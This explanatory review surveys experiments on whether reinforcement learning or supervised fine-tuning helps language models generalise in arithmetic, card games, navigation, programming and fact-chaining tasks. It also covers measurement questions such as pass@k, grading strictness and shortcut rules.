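Exploratory generalisation means applying a known method to harder problems of the same type. For addition, the training set might contain two-digit sums and the test set five-digit sums. OMEGA rates problems of each type by complexity, and its training set includes only those up to a cutoff.

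Compositional generalisation means combining skills the model learned separately. Sun and colleagues require problems that can't be solved by applying one skill after the other, so (23 + 45) × 2 is a weak example, because the model can add and then multiply. A problem closer to their definition is to find two positive whole numbers that add up to 68 and have 17 as their greatest common divisor. Finding the answer, 17 and 51, requires using addition and common factors together.

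A test of whether a model can combine skills needs a baseline that accounts for its errors on each skill alone. If a model adds correctly 90% of the time and multiplies correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will solve about 81% of problems that require one addition and one multiplication. Only a score well below that suggests the model has difficulty combining the two skills.

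Transformative generalisation means finding a different method because the familiar one fails or becomes impractical. For example, a model trained to add short lists one number at a time might be asked to add all the whole numbers from 137 to 862. Pairing the smallest number with the largest, and continuing inward, gives 363 pairs that each total 999, so the answer is 362,637. The pretraining data of many models will include this trick, so a pass might mean only that the model recalled it.

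Sun and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each experiment. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the levels of complexity used in training and by 53 points at higher levels. On greatest-common-divisor problems, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy on level 3 only from 6% to 10%, and accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3% even after training on levels 1 to 4.

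Gains on separate skills mostly did not carry over to problems that combined those skills. Training raised accuracy on one type of polygon problem by nearly 70 points, from a starting point of 13%, but accuracy on most combined problems rose by about 6 points at most. The exceptions were problems combining two pairs of closely related skills, where accuracy rose by 7.5 and 15 points.

On transformative tests, whose problems are meant to require a new method, accuracy usually stayed near zero. Accuracy on one set rose by 10 points, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that the model was still using the old method, which worked on the easier problems. Such a test can show whether a model has learned a new method only if the old one fails on every question.

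*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same three categories to programming in its DELTA benchmark. In one compositional test, a model trains on simulations of a ball in a rotating box and of a rotating object in a fixed box, and is then tested on a rotating object in a rotating box. Models combined what they had learned far more successfully than in OMEGA, perhaps because pieces of code fit together more easily than mathematical strategies do.

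OMEGA also reports that training can weaken related skills. After training on matrix problems, the model gained 56 points on the familiar kind, but its accuracy on variants that needed a different method fell from 70% to about 40%. Tests for losses should therefore include tasks closely related to the trained one, as well as distant ones such as translation. For example, a model rewarded only for addition should also be tested on subtraction, because it might start adding the numbers and answer 68 to 45 − 23.

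### Separating correctness from format

All of these scores depend on how the grader finds the answer, so Du and colleagues report a strict score, a lenient score and the tag rate. The strict score requires the tags, following the same rule as their reward. The lenient score is based on the tagged answer if there is one and otherwise on the last number in the response.

Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the tag rate. In a short run with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, strict accuracy rose from 5% to 17.5% and the tag rate from 9% to 53%. Lenient accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 31%. If it had stayed at 27.5%, the higher tag rate alone would have raised strict accuracy to about 15%.

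Tests on new tasks need to separate formatting from skill, because a format habit can transfer too. When Du and colleagues trained the model on GSM8K and tested it on MATH-500, which has harder problems, strict accuracy rose by 13 percentage points and lenient accuracy by 3. The strict score alone would have looked like good evidence that a mathematical skill had generalised.

Lenient grading can also cause errors. If a model writes "23 + 45 = 68" and then checks its work with "68 − 45 = 23", a grader that takes the last number will record 23 and mark the answer wrong. Another useful check is to show the base model a few solved examples in the prompt. In another comparison by Du and colleagues, this raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 40% to 75%, compared with 76% for the trained model. On MATH-500, the examples closed only about a third of the gap between the two models.

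### Counting several attempts

A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts will usually fail a test that allows one. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, averaged over the problems in the test. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n responses to each problem, with n at least as large as k, and counting the c correct ones. The estimate for one problem is

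1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k responses that contain no correct one.

Suppose a model answers "58 + 17 =" ten times and is right twice, and we want to estimate pass@5. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten responses, C(8, 5) = 56 contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Chen and colleagues show that the more obvious method, computing 1 − 0.8^5 from the observed success rate of 0.2, is biased. It gives about 0.67 here, and it is too low on average because it amounts to drawing five times from the ten responses with replacement, so the same failure can count more than once.

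Pass@k for a whole test can't be calculated from the average success rate either. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token but got right after reinforcement learning, and sampled the base model 64 times on each. Its average success rate (pass@1) was 0.235. If every problem had that success rate, pass@8 would be 0.88, but the measured value was 0.78 because some problems were much harder than others. By k = 64, the base model had solved all 29.

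Researchers use results like this in the dispute over whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems, but when answers are short, a model can score well by luck if k is large. The sum of two two-digit numbers lies between 20 and 198, which leaves 179 possibilities. A model that guessed among them at random would be right on 0.6% of single attempts, but its pass@128 would be 51%. A model that could work out only the last digit and guessed the rest would have a pass@64 of 97%.

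Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score when someone who already knows the tests picks the best response. Lucky guesses were less of a problem for them because their model wrote programs, and each program had to pass 7.7 tests on average. To account for guessing in arithmetic, the tester can use longer numbers, require correct working, or report the score that guessing would get.

Test results also depend on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. For one of Chen and colleagues' models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred attempts. Comparing a base model and a trained one at the same temperature can therefore favour either model.

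### Partial rules that pass

*Learning to Execute* (2014), an early paper on neural networks that predict the output of programs, lists ways to score well on addition without learning the full method. A network could add each column and ignore carries, or memorise all the two-digit sums and use them to add longer numbers in pieces. The researchers could not tell how much their network relied on such shortcuts, because the test questions came from the same distribution as the training questions.

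Checking the steps as well as the answer exposes some shortcuts. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cites work on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, in which models that produced the correct final grid often failed the intermediate steps that should have led to it. But written steps are output, just as the answer is, so a model could also produce them by partial rules.

If a model gets 300 random sums right, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on sums of that kind is below 1%. But a random test can miss rare failures. For example, a rule that can follow a carry through at most five consecutive columns that total 9 would fail on about two in a million random ten-digit sums, so even a test of 10,000 questions would probably miss the fault. The single question 4,444,444 + 5,555,556 would expose it, because the carry passes through six such columns. That question would not expose a rule that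 can follow a carry through six columns but no more.

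## Experiments that compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning

To find out what reinforcement learning contributes, researchers can train two copies of a model on the same task, one by reinforcement learning and one by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and give both a test that differs from the training. Chu and colleagues ran the comparison that most later work responds to, and their paper's title, "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes", became a slogan. Other teams have since changed the training data and reached different conclusions.

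### A card game with a changed rule

Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images. In their card game, the model sees four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's value exactly once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt gives these values. For an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 is correct in training, but the test requires a different equation, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3.

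The other task was to follow written directions through city streets. Training used compass directions, such as "north", and testing used relative ones, such as "left". Each task had a text version and an image version. The team also tested changes in appearance alone, such as red cards after training on black ones. Both methods started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model) and used the same amount of computation.

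| Test | Shared starting point | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game in images, new card values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation in text, new commands | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation in images, new commands | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card game in images, new card colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
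| Navigation in images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The scores for new commands count single steps rather than whole routes. The scores for new cities match completing 3 of the benchmark's 18 routes at the start, 14 after RL and 2 after SFT, so the drop after SFT probably reflects completing one fewer route.

SFT made the model worse on every test, and in text navigation the model lost almost all of its ability to use the new commands. Reinforcement learning helped on every test, but it added only 3.5 points on the text card game. The model still failed on 85% of hands, even with up to five attempts at each and a message from the checker after every failure. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts, reinforcement learning added about 0.5 points with one attempt, 3 points with five and 6 points with ten. Much of what carried over to the new rule may therefore have been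 skill at revising a rejected answer rather than at arithmetic.

The experiment also doesn't compare reinforcement learning alone with SFT alone, because both runs began from a model that had already had some SFT. Without it, every reinforcement learning run failed, because the checker couldn't score the original model's rambling responses. Reinforcement learning also failed to fix a checkpoint that had received far too much SFT and got under 1% of navigation steps right with the new commands. Reinforcement learning seems to have built on an ability to follow new rules that the usual starting checkpoint still had but lost with further SFT.

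Chu and colleagues tested whether their SFT data were at fault by using examples that included mistakes and the checker's messages. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that the problem lay in SFT itself. But these examples also used only one rule for the face cards.

### Varied prompts and written working

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They suspected that a model learns to ignore its instructions if they are identical in every training example.

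To check this, they wrote prompts that stated a new rule but graded the responses by the old one. After SFT on bare answers to 10,000 hands, Llama scored 71% under the original rule. It scored 0% when both the prompt and the grading counted face cards as 5. When the prompt stated a new value but the grading followed the old rule, it scored 68%, so it was still applying the rule it had learned in training. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 1% on this last test, so on the card game the explanation fits Llama but not Qwen.

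Lin and colleagues then changed the SFT data in two ways. They varied the value of the face cards across examples, using values such as 8 and 9, and stated the value in the prompt. Separately, they used example responses with written reasoning before the equation. The table gives Llama's scores.

| Training | Original rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Hands with numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
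|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on bare answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| SFT on bare answers, varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| SFT on worked answers | 96% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 18% |
| SFT on worked answers, varied prompts | 97% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 65% | 37% |

In Sokoban, varied prompts alone raised success with renamed commands from 0% to between 84% and 92% across the two models. In the card game, varied prompts helped a great deal when face cards were worth 5, but hardly at all under the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested.

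Stored answers may explain the difference. With face cards worth 10, every hand is a set of four numbers from 1 to 10, and there are only 715 such sets. Ten thousand examples probably include nearly all of the common ones, so a model could do well by storing a solution to each. If the jack is worth 5 instead, the hand is still one of the 715 sets, and a model that reads the rule can recall the stored solution. If the jack is worth 11, the hand is not one of those sets, so the model has no stored solution to recall. Lin and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the fall from 64% to 6%. Worked answers would help because the model can calculate with an unfamiliar number, check the result and try again before it gives an equation.

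Under the same 11–12–13 rule, reinforcement learning reached only 15% in the experiment by Chu and colleagues, where the responses were equations without written reasoning. It reached 76% and 80% in the two models that Lin and colleagues trained to reason in writing. The comparison is rough because the underlying models and the number of attempts differ, but written reasoning appears to have mattered much more on this test than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

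The claim that SFT can match or beat reinforcement learning has weaker support. The worked answers came from Qwen3-8B, another Alibaba model, after Lin and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning on the same games, so SFT was copying the product of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning runs in the comparison may also have been poor. In ordinary Sokoban, Llama reached only 43% with reinforcement learning, against 99% with SFT on worked answers. For each method, they reported the checkpoint with the best average on the same tests shown in the table, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high.

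They also tried penalising SFT for moving the model away from its starting point, since reinforcement learning tends to keep the model closer to it. For Llama, the best of these penalties raised accuracy with face cards worth 7 from 0% to 25%, but lowered accuracy under the original rule from 71% to 56%. SFT with varied prompts was far more accurate under both rules.

### From mathematics to other subjects

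Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether training on mathematics helps with other kinds of task. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, models trained by reinforcement learning improved on other reasoning tasks and on tasks that need little reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often made models worse at the second kind. But the SFT examples came from a larger model, according to Hou and colleagues, so the two methods differed in where the training responses came from as well as in how the model learned from them.

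Hou and colleagues tried to separate these factors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks in other areas, including science, planning and common sense. For SFT they collected responses from the larger Qwen3-14B and from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained by reinforcement learning.

| Training | SFT examples | Average score on the twelve benchmarks |
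|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 43.8 |
| SFT, one correct response per problem, from Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, one correct response per problem, from the RL-trained copy | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, one correct response per problem, 70% from the RL-trained copy | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT, as many responses as in RL, from Qwen3-14B | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT, as many responses as in RL, from the RL-trained copy | 138,264 | 43.7 |
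| SFT, as many responses as in RL, 90% from the RL-trained copy | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

SFT did clearly worse than reinforcement learning when it was trained on one response per problem. But reinforcement learning had used eight rollouts per problem, so Hou and colleagues matched the data in stages. They first kept only the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during reinforcement learning, and SFT's general scores rose despite having fewer examples to train on. They then gave SFT as many correct responses to each problem as reinforcement learning had found, 39,623 in all, which nearly closed the gap. Adding 98,641 incorrect responses closed the rest.

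Although SFT makes incorrect responses more likely, training on them may have helped because much of their working was sound. Two other language models judged the working to be correct or mostly correct in 82% and 91% of the incorrect responses they checked. For example, a response can use a mostly sound method, adding 3 and 5, then 20 and 40, but write 86 instead of 68. Replacing about 10,000 incorrect responses with new correct ones made little difference, with an average score of 43.4. Longer training alone did not explain the benefit, since three passes over the 39,623 correct responses took nearly as much computation as one pass over the full set but produced a lower general score.

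The result of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) depends heavily on which model wrote the training responses. Even with all 138,264 responses from Qwen3-14B, SFT scored seven points below reinforcement learning. It matched reinforcement learning only when the responses came from a model already trained that way. This shows that SFT can pass on what reinforcement learning has found, but not that it could have replaced reinforcement learning.

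There is also little evidence that the 90/10 mixture outperforms reinforcement learning. It leads by 0.6 points, but each average has a standard error of about 0.4, which doesn't include variation between training runs. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was 50/50 and led by only 0.1 points.

### Scores below chance

Part of the original gap may have come from how answers were graded rather than from reasoning. The model trained on single responses from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, where guessing would score about 10%. Most likely, the grading software couldn't find a readable answer in most responses, perhaps because the model used the wrong format or ran out of space. This is an inference, since Hou and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

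Two of the twelve benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and a variant built from it, MMLU-Pro+, have a large effect on the averages. On the other ten, the scores that Hou and colleagues report for single responses from Qwen3-14B average 44.7 for reinforcement learning and 41.7 for SFT. Excluding the two benchmarks therefore shrinks the gap from 8.9 points to 3.0. For the 70/30 mixture, the gap shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.3, with only one response per problem.

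The untrained model may have had the same trouble, since it scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro and reinforcement learning raised this to 45.7%. Four benchmarks, including the two versions of MMLU-Pro, account for almost nine-tenths of reinforcement learning's total gain over the untrained model. Some of the apparent transfer from mathematics to other subjects could therefore come from learning to give answers in a readable form. A lenient score like the one Du and colleagues use would help to show whether it does.

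### Why more examples might help

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to the range of solution methods it contains. They had a language model label the methods in each response and found 138, many of them rare. Data with one response per problem covered 101 methods, and data with eight covered 132. They also trained a model only on responses that used the common methods. On MMLU-Pro, this model used the rare methods 455 times instead of 550, and was correct in 40 of those cases instead of 108. The drop in use is good evidence that the training data affect which methods a model tries. The drop in correct answers is harder to interpret, because unreadable answers would also count as wrong.

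Their theorem describes a similar effect in a one-layer transformer. Each question has K correct answers, each from a method with its own cue in the prompt. In a sum, one cue might suggest adding by columns and another might suggest rounding. The model already maps each cue to its answer, so training only adjusts how much it attends to each part of the prompt, in a single update. The SFT examples for each question mostly use one method and rarely use the others. The reinforcement learning update uses the exact average reward, with no sampling.

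Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) both succeed on prompts like those in training, which contain a mixture of cues. Each out-of-distribution prompt contains only one cue, and only the answer matching that cue is correct. After reinforcement learning, the probability of an error on these prompts shrinks in proportion to 1/K³, whichever cue appears. After SFT, it shrinks equally fast for any method that makes up at least 1/log K of the training examples for its question. For methods that make up 1/K or less, the SFT model is right at most half the time.

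This supports the idea that SFT neglects rare methods, but it gives weaker support to the idea that more data would fix the problem. The shares add up to 1, so at most log K methods can each have a share of 1/log K. If K were 100, that would be four methods. The result for reinforcement learning also assumes that the model starts with equal attention on every cue, so that training strengthens all the methods together. A real model starts with biases, and the amplification result of Barzdukas and colleagues suggests that reinforcement learning may strengthen them instead of evening them out.

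### Leaving out the hardest examples

GRPO in effect skips the problems that a model always or never solves, whereas SFT learns from every example. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* that this selection explains at least part of reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT in models that process images.

They sampled eight responses to each training example from the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. They called an example easy if all eight responses were correct, hard if none were, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT separately on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard examples. One task was to name the object in a photograph, with 100 categories and 100 training photographs in each.

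For the larger model, training on medium examples raised accuracy by 7.3 points on ordinary photographs and by 1.4 points on artistic renditions of objects. Training on hard examples raised accuracy on photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it on artistic renditions by 14.1. Training on easy examples did not lower accuracy on the renditions, but it raised accuracy on photographs only a little. The differences were much smaller on a second task, finding the object that a phrase describes. Lu and colleagues report that SFT generalised better than GRPO once they had removed the hard examples.

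The finding agrees with the improvement that Hou and colleagues saw when they dropped unsolved problems. The reason hard examples are harmful is less clear. Some may have wrong or ambiguous labels. They are also defined as examples whose answer the model did not give in eight attempts, so training on them probably moves the model furthest from its existing behaviour. The experiment varies difficulty and this distance together, so it can't show which one causes the harm.

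### How far reinforcement learning itself transfers

The claim that reinforcement learning generalises also needs qualification. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two sizes of Qwen2.5 to act over many turns in five simulated environments, including an online shop, a household and a crafting game. The models made eight attempts at each task.

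The training transferred well to harder tasks in the same environment. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Transfer between environments was much weaker. On average, training that model in one of the five environments raised its score there by about 41 points and its scores in the other four by about 3. The effect varied widely between pairs of environments. Training on search questions raised the shopping score by 18 points, while training in a simple grid world lowered it by 18.

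Xi and colleagues link these differences to the background knowledge each environment requires, what the model observes, and which actions it can take. For example, an agent trained on easy sums might manage harder ones in the same program but improve little on sums in an unfamiliar program with different commands. The researchers also report that training in several environments, together or one after another, gives better results across them, so variety in the training tasks matters for reinforcement learning too.

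### What belongs to the algorithm

SFT's failure under changed rules seems to come mostly from the training data. Developers can vary the prompts, include written working and supply more responses without changing the SFT objective. The slogan's word "memorises" is also misleading for much of this evidence. In Sokoban, for example, the model learned to solve the puzzle but kept using the old command names, which is a fixed habit rather than a set of stored answers.

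The source of the data is harder to separate from the algorithm. GRPO generates fresh responses and selects problems as part of training, but SFT gets similar data only if somebody samples and filters responses first. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues and Hou and colleagues, SFT did best when it used responses from models already trained with reinforcement learning. The photograph experiment by Lu and colleagues differs because its examples pair an image with an existing label.

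There is less evidence that reinforcement learning generalises better because it makes incorrect responses less likely. In the mathematics experiment, the SFT model that matched the reinforcement learning model had been trained to imitate nearly 100,000 incorrect responses. Shenfeld and colleagues' results on forgetting support the same conclusion.

A better-controlled comparison would start with a model that has had no reinforcement learning on the task and have it answer varied arithmetic problems, showing its steps. One copy would be trained on those responses with supervised fine-tuning. A second would also use supervised fine-tuning but write new responses as it improved, and a third would use reinforcement learning with the same number of rollouts. Comparing the first two copies would show how much fresh responses help, and comparing the last two would show what the reward-based update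 adds.

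## Experiments on skills the starting model lacks

In most of these comparisons, the starting model could already solve some of the training problems, either on its own or after SFT, so they don't test whether reinforcement learning can produce a skill the model lacks. Reinforcement learning could make a model reliable at 58 + 17 if it already answers correctly one time in five. It is harder to see how a model that never carries could learn to, because none of its rollouts would earn a reward for carrying.

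### The dispute over repeated attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RLVR only makes existing solutions more likely. They used pass@k to compare base models with their RLVR-trained versions across several model families, sizes, benchmarks and training algorithms. According to a summary by Sun and colleagues in their paper on the DELTA benchmark, the trained models did better when k was small, but the base models equalled or overtook them when k was large. Yue and colleagues conclude that all the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model. They also report that the base model could solve some problems that the trained model no longer solved.

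Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt but lower it over many attempts. Suppose the base model answers each of two sums correctly 30% of the time, and training raises its success on one to 90% but lowers it on the other to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 30% to 45%. But with 20 attempts at each sum, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same pattern when the trained model's chance of success within 256 attempts fell below the base model's.

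Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *ProRL*. According to Sun and colleagues, the paper found that prolonged reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model solves on tasks where the base model does poorly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

The two findings are compatible. Training can add solutions to a few problems while removing solutions to many others, in which case the base model would still have the higher benchmark average at large k. When the base model does poorly on a task, training has few solutions to remove, so any it adds are easier to see.

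Whether a model counts as lacking a skill also depends on how many attempts it gets. With unlimited attempts, a language model would eventually produce any answer, because it gives every token at least a tiny probability. Wang and colleagues set their threshold at 128 attempts, but a model that solves a problem about 2% of the time could still fail it 128 times in a row.

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* that most of this research used off-the-shelf models with undisclosed training data. If a model succeeds after reinforcement learning, it may have already seen the method in pretraining. Several teams have therefore built experiments in which they control, or at least test, what the model knew beforehand.

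### Multiplication with few worked examples

Tsilivis and colleagues pretrained small models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 808,000 problems multiplying two numbers of four, five or seven digits each. A fixed share of the examples showed the full working of school long multiplication before the answer, and the rest gave only the answer. The researchers then switched to GRPO at various points in pretraining.

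When only 10% or 25% of the examples included working, the pretrained models scored close to zero if they always chose the most probable token. When they sampled at random, accuracy in some runs suddenly jumped to roughly the share of worked examples, because the models wrote out the working about that often and were then almost always right. Otherwise they guessed the answer, and a blind guess at the ten-digit product of two five-digit numbers is right about once in 10 billion attempts. After GRPO, the models that had learned the working wrote it out consistently, and their accuracy when always choosing the most probable token rose from about 0% to 100%.

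Tsilivis and colleagues describe this ability as almost absent before reinforcement learning, but it was present by the test that Yue and colleagues use. A model that writes a correct worked solution in a tenth of its attempts has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. Whether this training run produced a new ability or only amplified an existing one therefore depends on the measure used.

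The rise was rapid because short guesses are almost never right in multiplication. Nearly all the correct responses are ones in which the model works through the problem, so the reward favours doing so much more strongly than it did in the task with lists of +1 and −1.

Reinforcement learning failed in the hardest setting, where the numbers had seven digits and 10% of the examples showed the working. None of the three pretraining runs learned the method shown in those examples, even after 38 hours of GPU computation, so GRPO had almost no correct answers to reward.

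Tsilivis and colleagues got a less clear-cut result with Llama 3.2 3B, which had ordinary pretraining. They fine-tuned it on GSM8K problems, only 5% of which included step-by-step solutions, then applied GRPO. Accuracy quickly reached the level of a model fine-tuned only on examples with such solutions, then kept rising. By the end, the responses no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suggest that the model first recovered the method in those examples and later drew on its pretraining, which would mean even the later gains came from something it had already learned.

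### Addition with longer numbers

A student project for a 2025 Stanford course tested addition on two very small instruction-tuned models. It trained the smaller model (135 million parameters) on sums of up to four digits and tested it on up to seven. It trained the larger model (360 million) on up to ten digits and tested it on up to twenty. Before training, the larger model got about 20% of five-digit sums right and almost none with ten digits or more.

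SFT on bare answers was the best method for both models on numbers longer than those in training. SFT on worked column addition did well at the trained lengths, but performance dropped steeply on longer numbers. Models trained this way had learned to add single digits and carry, but on longer numbers they picked the wrong digits to add.

GRPO alone did not raise the larger model's accuracy. Its reward gave partial credit according to how many characters the model would have to change to reach the correct answer. An answer of the right length with every digit wrong scored −1, and a longer wrong answer scored less. The model gradually shifted to answers of roughly the right length made mostly of one repeated digit. Eventually its answers always scored −1, which left GRPO with no signal to correct the problem.

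Starting GRPO after some SFT on worked examples brought the larger model's answers closer to the correct digits than SFT alone did, but it did not make more of them entirely correct. This is one student's work with tiny models and only four rollouts per question, so it is weak evidence about larger systems. It illustrates that partial credit can lead a model away from addition as well as towards it.

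### Programs the base model could not write

Partial credit worked much better in one part of DELTA, the programming benchmark by Sun and colleagues. For that part, they adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In their version, the model writes the factory as a program in a new language. The program can remove the colour at the front of the tape and choose its next step based on that colour, or add a colour to the end. In one family of problems, called HAS, the factory must accept a tape only if it contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

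The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, wrote no fully correct program in 128 attempts at each of the 100 HAS test problems. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about one in 4,000, with 95% confidence. GRPO with a reward only for fully correct programs made no progress, as expected when every rollout in a group fails.

Sun and colleagues then trained the model in two stages. In the first, the reward was the fraction of test cases that a program passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps, and fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. In the second stage, only fully correct programs earned a reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

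They call this rise grokking, a term for a network that first memorises its training data and much later starts to generalise. The comparison is loose, because this model also failed on its training problems until the rise began. A simpler explanation is that the success rate compounded. Each step used 768 rollouts, so a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce a correct program about every 13 steps. A single success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about 3.9, which makes further successes more likely. Compound growth looks flat for a long time and then sudden, even if nothing changes suddenly inside the model.

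Two changes made the rise happen sooner. One put earlier successful programs back into the training groups, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. The other showed the model which test cases its program had failed and let it continue, but this made training less stable.

Easier problems could replace the partial credit, but only if they were the right kind. After some basic exercises, one copy of the model practised recognising repeated colour patterns, and another practised treating the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. The two kinds of exercise were about equally difficult. The copy that practised patterns then mastered HAS, while the other copy's success rate stayed low. This is good evidence that the model built on something specific it had learned, since general practice with the new language would have helped both copies.

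Partial credit did not always work either. On a harder family called PREPEND, programs passed somewhat more test cases as training went on, but none passed them all.

It is less certain that the model learned a new strategy for HAS. The language was new, but Sun and colleagues compare the puzzles to building finite-state automata, simple machines that read symbols one at a time. Many computer science textbooks cover these machines, and finding a fixed sequence in a string is a standard exercise. The model may have known the idea and needed only to learn how to express it with the few operations available. Sun and colleagues argue, however, that those restrictions call for distinctive reasoning. Asking the base model to solve the same problems in Python would help show how much it already knew.

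The HAS test used new colour sequences but the same kind of problem. To test for wider transfer, Sun and colleagues used a different task, writing programs that simulate objects bouncing inside moving containers. The starting model could already solve some of the basic problems, so they rewarded only fully correct programs from the start of training. They trained the model on 6,000 problems of six types, and success on these jumped to about 70% near step 200.

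| Test after training on the basic problems | Fully correct programs |
|---|---|
| New basic problems | 70–85% |
| Easy variants | 50–75% |
| Medium variants | 15–50% |
| Hard variants | under 10% |
| Combinations of two trained skills | 60–70% |
| Special cases that need a new approach, such as perfectly periodic motion | near 0% |

The model had solved almost none of the combined problems before training. Besides the ease of fitting pieces of code together, familiarity may have helped, since bouncing-ball simulations are a popular informal test of language models and the pretraining data may well have included similar code. The strongest evidence for transfer therefore comes from a task that the model could already partly do, and there is little evidence of transfer on the tasks that most clearly show learning from zero.

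### Combining skills learned separately

A model can gain a new ability by combining skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models do this during reinforcement learning. For example, if g adds 45 and f doubles, a model that knows both might learn to compute f(g(23)) = 136.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested a similar claim with facts about invented people. Some questions required the model to recall facts from training, others required it to read new facts in the prompt, and combined questions required both. For example, a combined question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new editor. The model might have to read who the editor is, then recall who the partner is and what the partner does. Each question linked two to five facts.

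The held-out questions had three levels of difficulty. The easiest used sequences of relations from training, such as "business partner, then occupation", but with different people. The next level used relations from training in new sequences. The hardest included at least one relation that did not appear in any training question.

After SFT on combined questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B had 90% accuracy on familiar sequences and 76% on new ones, but only 18% on questions with a new relation. (Another table in the paper gives 8% for what seems to be the same test.) After SFT on the two separate skills instead, it had 35%, 28% and 24% on the same three tests. Cheng and colleagues then applied GRPO with 12,800 combined questions, which nearly doubled the accuracy of the model trained on the separate skills on all three tests. On questions with a new relation, GRPO did more than twice as well as further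 SFT on the same training questions.

Models that had learned only one of the two skills did not generalise well after the same reinforcement learning. Initial accuracy did not explain the difference, since two models trained on small amounts of combined data started with about the same accuracy as the model with both skills but gained almost nothing.

Cheng and colleagues also applied the pass@k test, with up to 512 attempts. When the starting model had learned the skills separately, the version trained by reinforcement learning stayed well ahead of it at every number of attempts. When the starting model had learned from combined questions, the gap had closed by 32 attempts. They conclude that reinforcement learning creates a new skill if the model already has the component skills, and otherwise only amplifies existing ones.

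The persistent gap is the best evidence here against the view of Yue and colleagues, but the starting model already had some of the combined skill. It answered between 24% and 35% of combined questions correctly, and as few as 50 combined examples improved it noticeably, whichever training method the researchers used. Before reinforcement learning, 86% of its errors came from facts it should have read in the prompt, and they usually occurred early in the chain. Afterwards, 70% came from facts it should have recalled, and they occurred much later. The same kind of SFT gave high accuracy on questions that needed only the prompt. Reinforcement learning therefore seems mainly to have taught the model to use its reading skill where it had often failed to.

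*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) reports a different result on four established tests of recombination. In one of these, SCAN, the model turns commands into actions, so "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. Training covers every word and every rule for combining words, but not the combinations used in the test. One version also requires longer outputs than the training examples do.

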